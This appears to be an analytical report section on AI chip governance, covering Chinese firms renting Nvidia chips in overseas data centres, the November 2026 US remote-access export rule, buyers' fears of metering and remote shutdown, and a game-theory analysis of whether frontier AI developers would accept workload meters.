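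Investigators could learn more from tracing the 50,000 chips than from the refusal. If they matched serial numbers from Nvidia's sales records to machines in Megaspeed's warehouses, Megaspeed would have a good defence, even if it had treated the inspectors badly. If chips with those serial numbers turned up in data centres in China, investigators would still have to establish who had sent them there.

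## Renting chips abroad instead of buying them

Even if all the chips Megaspeed imported are in Southeast Asia, companies in China could still have used them over the internet. A tenant rents time on chips in somebody else's data centre, sends in its programs and data, and gets the results back, without owning or importing a chip. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that in the mid-2020s Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but appeared to be free to rent them, so demand moved to data centres in neighbouring countries.

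In the invented market, a buyer who rejected a governance feature ended up with an ungoverned chip, but a tenant can use a governed chip without being affected by the feature. If the two evasion-minded units in that market rented chips with location checks, coverage would be 100% for both compute and risk, but the checks would detect none of their dangerous uses.

### Which features would bind a tenant

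A location check binds only the landlord, so a tenant in Beijing has no reason to object to one.

An offline licence affects the tenant through the landlord. If a regulator learned that a forbidden tenant was using a data centre, it could stop renewing the licences for the chips there, which would halt every tenant's work on them. But the licence doesn't identify the tenant, so the regulator would have to rely on the landlord's application or an audit. A tenant also has less to lose than an owner, because it could look for another landlord, while the owner would be left with chips that don't run.

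Workload metering would record a large training run whether the owner or a tenant ran it. But under Shavit's proposal, the inspector also needs the developer's transcript of the run, and a developer that rents its chips may be in a country where the inspector has no authority. A simple clock-cycle counter would help even less, because it adds up the work of all the tenants.

The audit of cloud providers that Avellar and Grunewald suggest would be more direct, because providers already record how many chips each customer uses so they can bill for them. The American rule of November 2026 depends on similar information.

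### ByteDance's rentals

ByteDance is the best-documented renter. Since February 2025, it has leased servers with H100 chips in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud, which was founded in late 2023. In 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported plans for a much larger cluster there, with 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in 500 racks. The hardware would be worth about $2.5 billion, according to *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* in Tom's Hardware. Aolani then had only about $100 million worth of hardware, and it wasn't clear who was paying for the expansion. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

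On 21 September, Aolani announced an agreement with Nvidia that would raise its total capacity above 100 megawatts, with sites in Malaysia and the Philippines planned for early 2027, according to 界面's *Aolani与英伟达合作，在东南亚扩建AI算力中心基础设施* (2026).

ByteDance has also rented chips in Europe. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway*, reports that its Singapore subsidiary Spring signed a deal with Nscale, a British AI cloud provider, for chips in a Norwegian data centre. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The evidence for this case is stronger than for the Malaysian and Indonesian ones because it comes from company filings, while the other two were plans described by unnamed sources.

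These deals show that a very large buyer will accept rented chips when it can't buy them, but they don't show that ByteDance was avoiding a governance feature. American law kept B200s out of China whether or not they had such a feature, and Nvidia said at the time that the export rules allowed clouds like these "by design". ByteDance also had ordinary reasons to want computers abroad. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* notes that the company earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle.

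Other Chinese companies seem to agree. On 12 November, after the scandal over Jensen Huang broke, Reuters reported that some had contacted data-centre operators abroad to reserve Nvidia chips before Washington tightened the rules. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same, and smaller AI labs were considering it. The report, carried by Hindustan Times, relies on three unnamed people and doesn't say how many chips were involved, so it suggests that companies are worried but doesn't show how large the market is.

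### Price, delay and secrecy

A company that rents out chips has to recover what it paid for them. Aolani's planned hardware works out to about $69,000 per B200. Over four years of constant use, that comes to about $2 an hour, before electricity, buildings, staff and profit.

Whether renting is cheaper than buying depends on how long the tenant needs the chip. If *P* is the price of a chip, *r* the hourly rent and *o* the owner's hourly running cost, buying becomes cheaper after *H* hours of use:

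*H = P / (r − o)*

Suppose, for illustration, that an H200 rents for $3.50 an hour and costs an owner $0.50 an hour to run. At the ordinary price of about $39,000, buying becomes cheaper than renting after 13,000 hours, or about 18 months of constant use. At the recent grey-market asking price of about $112,500, buying becomes cheaper only after 37,500 hours, or more than four years. A company that can buy only from smugglers therefore has a much stronger reason to rent than one in a country where Nvidia sells freely.

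Renting can also be quicker than buying. A customer can start work as soon as a provider has chips free, while licensed H200s have been delayed in Hong Kong. The customer may get a better chip as well, since the B200 has more than twice the H200's rated processing performance. A customer who needs a large cluster, though, may have to wait for the provider to build it.

The disadvantage of renting is that the customer has to trust another company with its programs and data, and that company knows who is paying. Outsiders may learn much less. Morales reports that Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing didn't mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

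Buyers with the most to hide may prefer keeping smuggled chips on their own premises to renting chips abroad. The Reuters report cites procurement records showing that a Chinese university on an American blacklist, with deep ties to the army, bought H200s in October. That is only one purchase, and the university may never have considered renting. But if military users generally prefer to own their chips, rules on renting will mostly affect commercial companies.

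Some of those companies might then turn to smugglers. Reuters found that traders in China had begun to stockpile restricted Nvidia chips because buyers feared a crackdown on smuggling. Stricter rules on renting could increase demand for smuggled chips, which would make location checks more important.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule in mid-November as an interim final rule. It took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

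A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo.

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

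*1,979 × 8 = 15,832*

A Chinese tenant could use up to 757 H100s without triggering the requirement, since 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is just under 758. Exceeding the threshold would take 334 of the faster B200s, according to National Law Review. The cluster planned in Malaysia would be 108 times the threshold, and the 2,000 chips in Norway about six times.

BIS adds up a tenant's chips across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work as one system. The rule also covers indirect use, for example when a customer outside China trains models for a Chinese company. An operator that takes on a large Chinese tenant after the chips have arrived needs a licence for the change of use. The one exception is for systems that only rank or recommend products or content, such as those online shops and social media companies use.

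BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. A company with American headquarters is exempt if its supplier files monthly reports, but the exemption doesn't cover the rule on Chinese tenants. Holland & Knight lists a similar licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which the other law firms' summaries don't mention.

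Data centres that already serve Chinese tenants above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they keep serving these tenants without one after that date, they may face export restrictions.

Suppliers also have to find out who their customers' customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a data centre's refusal or inability to provide enough information is a warning sign. BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

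This makes suppliers hesitate to sell to a data centre that refuses to answer. Like the audits in the invented market, it could persuade operators with nothing to hide to cooperate. An operator whose policy is to keep its tenants' names secret now has to give up either that policy or its supply of chips. But an operator that already has all the chips it needs has less to lose from staying silent, although it still needs a licence for large Chinese tenants.

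### What the rule leaves open

Tenants too small to fall under the rule can still do a lot of computing. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would do about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. That is roughly a quarter of the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The rule therefore makes it hard to train the largest models on rented chips, but a Chinese university or start-up could continue to rent for smaller projects.

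The rule covers only chips subject to American export law. These include many chips made abroad with American technology, but not chips designed and made entirely without it. A data centre could in principle rent chips outside the rule to Chinese companies at any scale. But Chinese chipmakers have had trouble meeting demand at home, so they seem unlikely to export large numbers of chips soon.

The limit on Chinese tenants applies in every foreign country, but it depends on what suppliers know, which local authorities can make easier or harder to find out. Norway and the Philippines aren't on the list of countries where nearly every non-American buyer needs a licence, but BIS can add countries to it. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and trade blacklistings, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan,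 2026).

Malaysia, for one, doesn't want to look permissive. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the government said data centres had to follow the American rules. The trade minister had already said they would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia enforces the disclosure requirement, suppliers will be able to compare the disclosures with what a data centre tells them.

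National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have never been exported. A rule based on exports therefore covers less than a rule on who may use the chips.

### Cost and legal authority

The most immediate problem for operators is delay. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, expects new projects with Chinese links to take months longer. He told CNA (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*) that lenders are hesitating too, because operators can't say when their chips will arrive. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia has told partners in the region that it is temporarily suspending shipments.

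Operators with no Chinese customers also have to pay for customer checks. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to investigate who owns their customers, track how much computing each group of customers uses, and include rights to audit and suspend tenants in their contracts. American cloud companies have an advantage because they don't need the new country licences. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the result as a "two-tier operating environment". A Singaporean bank could avoid the licensing delay by renting from Amazon or Microsoft, but this is harder for a national AI project that wants to own its chips.

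The government argues that the old rules made little sense without the new one. A Chinese company barred from buying a chip because it could train a dangerous model on it poses much the same danger if it rents that chip in Malaysia. BIS (2026) says the rule ensures that companies cannot use data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. In the text of the rule, BIS also says it will make it harder for such companies to train advanced models, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. This is a good argument for regulating large rentals, but it doesn't settle whether BIS has the power to do so.

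BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for its authority to restrict remote access to chips. But it had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. Its support for the bill weakens its claim that it already had that authority.

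BIS also says that part of the prohibition has applied since 2023, when exporters began to need a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now reads that requirement as covering chips in a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about past deals "contestable". An operator that relied on the earlier advice has a reasonable complaint, especially because Nvidia was saying publicly that the rules allowed such rentals.

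The rule's legal basis looks strongest for new shipments, because export law has long let BIS restrict a sale based on how the buyer will use the goods. It looks weaker where an operator needs permission to keep providing a service on chips it has already installed. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House approved it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but as of mid-November the Senate had not acted. Unless the Senate acts before 17 February, an operator with a large Chinese tenant will have to apply for a licence, drop the tenant, or bet that BIS has exceeded its powers.

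## Companies and governments that fear exposure or shutdown

A bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Jakarta with no Chinese tenants and no plan to move its chips may still dislike a governance feature, because somebody could use it to learn about the buyer's work or stop its machines. These reluctant legitimate buyers accounted for eight of the 100 units in the invented market. American trade groups predict that there are enough such buyers in the real market for chipmakers to lose customers abroad. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the fears concern powers the bill doesn't require.

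### What a rival could infer from metering records

A meter that records only how long each chip ran is enough to estimate the size of a training run. The number of operations, *C*, is about

*C = 3,600 × h × s × u*

Here *h* is the number of chip-hours, *s* is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, and *u* is the share of that speed the software achieves.

Suppose a European company trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the software achieves 40% of that, the run takes about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A rival who saw the records but didn't know the 40% figure might guess 30% to 50%, and would estimate between 1.5 and 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That range is narrow enough to tell whether the company is training a serious competitor.

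The rival would learn much less about the model itself. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token (a word or part of a word) of training data. The run would produce a model with about 410 billion weights if it used 20 tokens per weight, or about 130 billion if it used 200. Both choices are plausible and take the same number of chip-hours.

Dated records would also expose the company's schedule. If 10,000 chips ran at full capacity for two months and then stopped, a rival could expect a new model fairly soon. A week's gap in the middle would suggest a fault or a change of plan. If the meter also recorded the kind of work, a shift from ordinary training to generating text might mean the company had started reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results.

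For a company that serves customers, chip use tracks sales. A cloud provider that rents chips at $3.50 an hour and logs 10 million rented chip-hours in a quarter takes in about $35 million. Anyone who saw the chip-hours before the provider published its results could estimate its revenue and trade on the estimate. The daily rise and fall in use would also roughly show which time zones the customers live in.

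Nvidia already receives some of this information through Fleet Intelligence, so it could do these calculations for any enrolled operator. An operator might worry more about Nvidia than about the US government, because Nvidia could tell when the operator is short of chips and also sells to its competitors.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that chipmakers could also use such features to enforce their own terms of service. Some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, against Nvidia's terms. A feature that detected this would help Nvidia keep charging more for data-centre chips. Even customers who have broken no law would then have a reason to avoid chips with the feature.

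### Who has a duty to keep such records private

Hospitals, banks, law firms, telecoms companies and defence contractors all have duties of confidentiality, but reporting their total chip-hours would rarely breach them. For example, a hospital that reports using 5,000 chip-hours in March reveals no information about its patients.

The transcripts in Shavit's scheme could expose more, because they include the training data. A hospital that trained a model on patient records would have to let an inspector check those records or find a way to prove what they contained without showing them. A law firm would have the same difficulty with clients' documents. The scheme is aimed at very large training runs, so few hospitals or law firms would have to deal with it soon. A defence ministry might object even to reporting its total use, since a sudden jump could reveal that it was preparing something.

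Cloud providers have the most immediate problem, because they hold other companies' secrets. TecnoAndroid lists questions that Nvidia's new requirement raises for European providers, including what telemetry they must send, how they must check customers and what paperwork an audit needs. Nvidia's announcement doesn't cover the requirement's effect on their contracts. A provider that has promised not to disclose a tenant's usage may have to renegotiate before installing the tool.

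### Ways to report less

Reporting only totals would do most to hide the timing of runs. If the European company reported one figure for the quarter, a rival couldn't tell whether it had done one run of 14.4 million chip-hours or ten smaller ones. The regulator couldn't tell either, and it wants to know this. A quarterly total also wouldn't address the cloud provider's fear, because its sales would still be easy to work out.

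Confidential computing could let the regulator check more data without showing all of it to its staff. The chip keeps data encrypted outside a sealed area, and even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. An inspector's program could run there, examine the transcript and release only an agreed result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes a similar arrangement, in which outside auditors evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. But the buyer has to trust whoever designed the sealed area. A company worried about a competitor might accept that, but a ministry worried about the United States would be relying on an American company to protect its secrets.

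The least revealing report is a proof that gives only a yes or a no. If the company had done a run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it could prove that it had done none above 10<sup>26</sup>, a threshold that a US executive order once used for reporting. The regulator would learn nothing else about the run.

This protection depends on how many questions the regulator can ask. If it knows that a run used between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations and can choose a new threshold each time, it can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale with each answer. After ten answers, it would know the size to within about 1%. To prevent this, the law would have to fix the question in advance. Even then, an honest developer might fear that a faulty meter would produce a wrong "yes", with no further detail to show what had gone wrong.

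*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes preventing leaks of trade secrets as an open research problem, so buyers can't yet get a finished product that prevents them. It also warns that governments could use badly designed features to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. A yes-or-no proof would limit that danger if the question stayed narrow. None of the three designs would help a buyer who mainly fears a shutdown.

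### Fear of an American off switch

Neither a location check nor Nvidia's tool can stop a chip from working. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) describes the tool's data collection as read-only, and Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* reports that Nvidia denied at launch that it had a kill switch. A foreign government might believe this and still worry that the next version could have one, especially if its cloud providers have to install the tool to keep buying chips.

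However, the same government already depends on Nvidia for drivers, replacement parts and firmware that only Nvidia can sign. In a serious dispute, Washington could order the company to withhold all of these. A location check therefore adds little danger. An offline licence adds much more, because the chips would stop on a predictable date instead of slowly becoming harder to maintain.

Suppose a ministry sees a 2% chance that the United States will refuse to renew its licences during a dispute, and a shutdown would cost it ten times the chips' price. That risk adds 20% of the chips' price to its aversion cost, more than the bank's 15% total in the earlier example. A year's supply of licences, stored in advance, would give the ministry time to find other chips and might halve the damage, cutting the figure to 10%. But it would also let a smuggler's customer use the chips for a year.

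The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, worries about hackers as well as governments. It argues that anyone who found a flaw in the security mechanism could locate sensitive government and military chips, or even disable them. American and allied buyers get the same chips, so theirs would have the flaw too, and older chips might keep it for years. This is a serious objection to a remote shutdown function but a weaker one to a simple ping, which exposes only a rough location. Still, any new software that answers outside messages gives attackers another possible target.

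The Center's warning about kill switches was based on an early version of the Chip Security Act, which told officials to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the current version "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the wording it quotes only means that the Act doesn't require them, which may not reassure a buyer who fears what a later government might do.

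### How governments outside China have acted

The best-known official reaction to the tracking proposals came from China, where regulators had several motives for discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses fighter jets to illustrate how American allies might react. It reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from or reconsidered buying the American F-35, partly because they feared that the United States could control it through its software.

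These decisions are more useful evidence than a survey or a speech because they involve real purchases by friendly governments. But CSIS also mentions rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy, and it doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effects of these other reasons. European governments can also buy a fighter made in Europe. CSIS expects chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit from distrust of American chips, but it doesn't name a chip that could replace Nvidia's. In the earlier model's terms, the governments may have a similar aversion cost for jets and chips, but their cost of leaving is much higher for chips.

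CSIS also predicts that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe will look for suppliers less tied to Washington. It gives no example of a government or company there that has changed an AI chip order because of a governance feature.

A government can fear American control and still want the information that American controls produce. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose more about which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent illegal re-exports, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate. Bloomberg had reported finding Nvidia hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that the machines originally went to an unnamed Malaysian customer. Nvidia had also suspended shipments to the region.

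The buyer's own government could run the checks. A Malaysian agency, for example, could operate the landmark servers, keep the detailed results and tell Washington only whether every chip was accounted for. This would reduce the fear that the United States was mapping the country's data centres. It wouldn't help a company that feared its own government, and the United States would have to trust the agency not to protect a favoured local firm.

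For offline licences, a local agency would need to hold a signing key. If the agency could renew licences by itself, buyers would be safe from a US shutdown, but the United States also couldn't stop any chips that the agency chose to protect. Petrie's two-thirds rule is a compromise under which the United States, in a group of three regulators, would need one of the other two to join its refusal. If one of them would do so in half of all disputes, the ministry's 2% chance of a shutdown would fall to 1%, and the added aversion cost would fall from 20% to 10%. Neither would fall if the ministry expected the other members to join every US refusal.

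### The forecast of lost customers

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in a statement on 2 March 2026. DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act* quotes the association's chief executive, John Neuffer, warning that rushing to legislate unproven features risked "undermining global trust" in American chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expects such features to need extra components, power and processing, and says that slower chips and privacy worries could lead countries to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

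The concern about slower chips doesn't apply well to pings because, as the Heritage Foundation points out, timing checks can work without hardware changes. The concern about trust is harder to dismiss, because a buyer can lose trust in a product that works perfectly.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has made the same forecast about a bill unrelated to on-chip features. In September 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority when chips were scarce. Its *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act* (2025) warned that foreign customers might "look to foreign competitors" because American supply would seem unreliable. That is a reasonable concern about such a bill. But since the Association expects such different rules to drive customers away, its forecast is weak evidence of how much buyers dislike a location check in particular.

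Another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, objects more to the government mandating location verification than to the feature itself. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, it accepts that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are. But it argues that a government requirement would make American AI products look controlled by Washington and push important customer countries towards alternatives. If this is right, a buyer might accept a check from Nvidia but reject an identical one ordered by Congress. The distinction has become less clear since Nvidia made its tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds and said they would use it for American government audits.

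Congress has also softened the mandate since the Association's statement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 later in March. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes it as light regulation that lets some existing security practices count as a mechanism. A foreign bank that would have refused a tracked chip might not mind a supplier's annual certificate.

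According to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026), six firms that track shipments of sensitive technology told congressional leaders in June that the verification bill would make American chipmakers more competitive, because sellers and customers could be surer that they were obeying the law. These firms have an interest in more tracking, as chipmakers do in less, but their reasoning is plausible. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* argues that reliable location checks could make the United States less likely to extend its export restrictions to more countries, so buyers there might get chips they would otherwise be refused.

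International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, sells Nvidia systems to customers in the region. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that the company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approved. He criticized the new licensing rules, which he said put honest, already vetted customers through another layer of checks and risked "vilifying an entire region". He saw the licensing process, rather than the tool, as the obstacle to getting chips. But he is a seller, and his customers may feel differently about sending telemetry to Nvidia.

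There seems to be no documented case of a buyer outside China refusing an AI chip because of a governance feature. Neither the Association nor the Center names one. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such buyers are rare. Until 30 November 2026, most buyers could leave Nvidia's tool uninstalled, and a bank that chose another supplier would have no reason to announce it. No buyer has yet had to decide whether to accept an offline licence on an AI chip, the feature that would probably worry foreign governments most.

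Nvidia's new requirement could provide better evidence, because it doesn't apply to AMD. If foreign neoclouds dislike the tool, AMD's share of their orders should rise by more than its share of orders from American neoclouds, which don't have to use it. Suppose AMD's share went from 10% to 15% abroad and from 10% to 12% in the United States. The extra three percentage points might be the effect of the tool. Researchers would have to leave out Southeast Asia, where Nvidia has suspended shipments for other reasons, and distinguish buyers who intend evasion from legitimate buyers who are reluctant to use the tool. They may also have little time to make the comparison, since the Chip Security Act would impose a location requirement on both companies.

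## Frontier AI developers and the metering of their own clusters

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They can buy or rent chips openly, so they don't need smugglers, and a location check would be little burden to them. They would mind workload metering most. A developer that would refuse to be the only one with meters might accept them if its rivals had them too, whereas a bank's aversion doesn't depend on what other banks do.

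### How much computing power they hold

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says there are "only a handful of actors" at the frontier, and that they typically train on more than 100,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's estimates, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it ran for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, it could do about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 30 times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

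Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned about 71% of the world total. That figure is more useful for identifying who could install meters than who trains frontier models. Google and Meta train models on their own chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use. Some of the five owners, such as Amazon and Microsoft, also rent chips to ordinary customers. Frontier developers' combined share is therefore probably well below 71%, though far above a single cluster's.

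If a developer with 10 of the 100 units in the invented market refused metering, coverage of compute would fall to 90%. A regulator would notice this far more easily than the loss of two units to smugglers. But the refusal could still seriously harm the scheme, because the unmetered chips would be the ones capable of the largest runs.

### Reasons to refuse

Metering records can reveal the size and timing of a training run, which rivals would like to know. Developers' treatment of outside evaluators suggests how much they care about such secrets. In September 2026 Anthropic promised evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This is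 a commentator's account, but it concerns two companies that had volunteered to give access.

Metering could also cost developers money through delays. If a faulty meter stopped 100,000 chips for a day, the lost computing time would be worth $8.4 million at the rent of $3.50 per chip per hour assumed earlier. A developer might also have to wait for an inspector to approve one run before starting the next.

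No trustworthy meter is available to install yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that on-chip metering needs more research and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop it. Wide deployment would take another four years. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

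A meter could also create evidence against its owner. Ansari points out that the European Union's AI Act and the since-revoked American executive order that set a reporting threshold both relied on developers to report their own computing totals. If a signed record from the chips contradicted a developer's report, a regulator could use it to prove a false statement. Someone suing over harm from a model might want the records too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to remain liable for such harm even when they comply with new safety laws, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Under such a rule, a developer that kept records would take on legal risk without getting immunity in return.

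The last reason is that developers who limit their training and prove it with a meter may lose customers to competitors who do neither. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It gives no figure for the cost.

### Reasons to accept

OpenAI also complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Metering could provide some of this information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* compares the situation to a security dilemma, in which each side breaks or abandons a rule because it suspects the other of doing so. If developers could verify each other's large runs, they would have less reason to race because of mistaken suspicions.

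The hardware that makes a meter trustworthy can also protect model weights from theft. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests encrypting the links between chips, which would help an inspector confirm how a cluster is connected and make it harder for an intruder to steal weights during training. Anthropic already trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to prevent such theft, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But a developer can encrypt its links or isolate its clusters without reporting anything to an outsider, so weight security is a reason to accept a meter only if the two are bundled.

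A developer might prefer metering to a more intrusive rule. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares limits on how companies use their computing power with having outside experts estimate each company's risk. The group's staff would prefer risk assessments if experts did them well, but they warn that a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing would apply equally to every frontier company, so a developer that distrusts the government might accept a meter to avoid having officials judge its research.

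Public trust matters partly because developers compete for staff. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The same could happen with metering, but Amodei has an obvious interest in giving this account, and engineers may be less likely to change jobs over metering than over other safety practices.

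### When each developer waits for the other

A simple game between two developers, A and B, illustrates the incentives. The payoffs are invented, and each developer gets zero if neither has meters. Metering lowers a developer's payoff by 2 through lost secrecy, delay and legal risk. If both accept meters, each also gains 5, because it can spend longer on safety without fearing that the other is secretly racing ahead. If only one accepts, it misses that gain and loses another 2 in business, while its unmetered rival gains 1. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

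| | B accepts metering | B refuses metering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A accepts metering** | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
| **A refuses metering** | 1, −4 | 0, 0 |

If developer B accepts meters, developer A does better by accepting them too, with a payoff of 3 rather than 1. If B refuses, A does better by refusing, with a payoff of 0 rather than −4. Both accepting and both refusing are therefore stable, so the developers could keep refusing meters even though both would be better off if they both accepted.

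Let *p* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will accept. A should accept when

*3p − 4(1 − p) > p*

which means that *p* has to be above two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to accept should still refuse.

A more private design that cut the cost of metering from 2 to 1 would lower this requirement, and A would then accept whenever it thought B was more likely than not to accept. A conditional promise would help even more. If each developer promised to switch on its meters only once the other had, neither could end up with −4, and neither would lose anything by promising.

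The quality of the meter also matters. Suppose each developer gets only a fraction *m* of the gain of 5, because a rival could hide some of its work on other chips. If both accept, each then gets *5m − 2*, which is more than the 1 from refusing only if *m* is above 60%. Below that, each developer does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses that term for the wider choice between slowing down and racing. The game could also become one if an unmetered developer stood to gain much more from its rival's restraint. If it gained 4 instead of 1, each developer would refuse even when sure that the other would accept. This could happen if a small lead let a developer use AI to build better AI and pull further ahead. A promise would no longer be enough, and a government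 would have to penalise refusal. A penalty above 1 would make both accepting stable again, but each developer might still refuse if it expected the other to refuse. A penalty above 4 would make accepting the best choice whatever the other did.

More rivals make agreement harder. Suppose A has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of accepting, and a refusal by any of them is as bad for A as B's refusal in the table. The chance that all four accept is about 66%, just short of the two-thirds that A needs. Chinese developers make agreement harder still, because an American law couldn't require meters in their data centres. Amodei wants stricter export controls partly for this reason. As InfoCom reports, he argues that a larger American lead over China would let companies develop their models more carefully. If so, American developers would lose less by accepting limits at home if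 a location check kept chips out of China.

The developers' recent conduct fits the table better than it fits the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI followed. Both companies have also slowed some of their training without an agreement, so moving first may hurt them less than the table assumes. But these steps were small compared with installing permanent meters on every cluster, and each company could reverse them.

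### What developers have agreed to

Google tracks the location of its in-house AI chips and other chips in its data centres, according to two people cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Tracking chips' location for its own use is very different from recording their usage for a regulator, but it shows that a frontier developer can find chip monitoring worthwhile when it controls the results.

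OpenAI asked for more secure chips in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024). It wanted processors that could prove their identity by attestation, and model weights that only authorised processors could decrypt, so that stolen weights would be useless. A trusted meter would need some of the same hardware. But OpenAI proposed these features to keep intruders out, and it didn't offer to let outsiders see how much computing it did.

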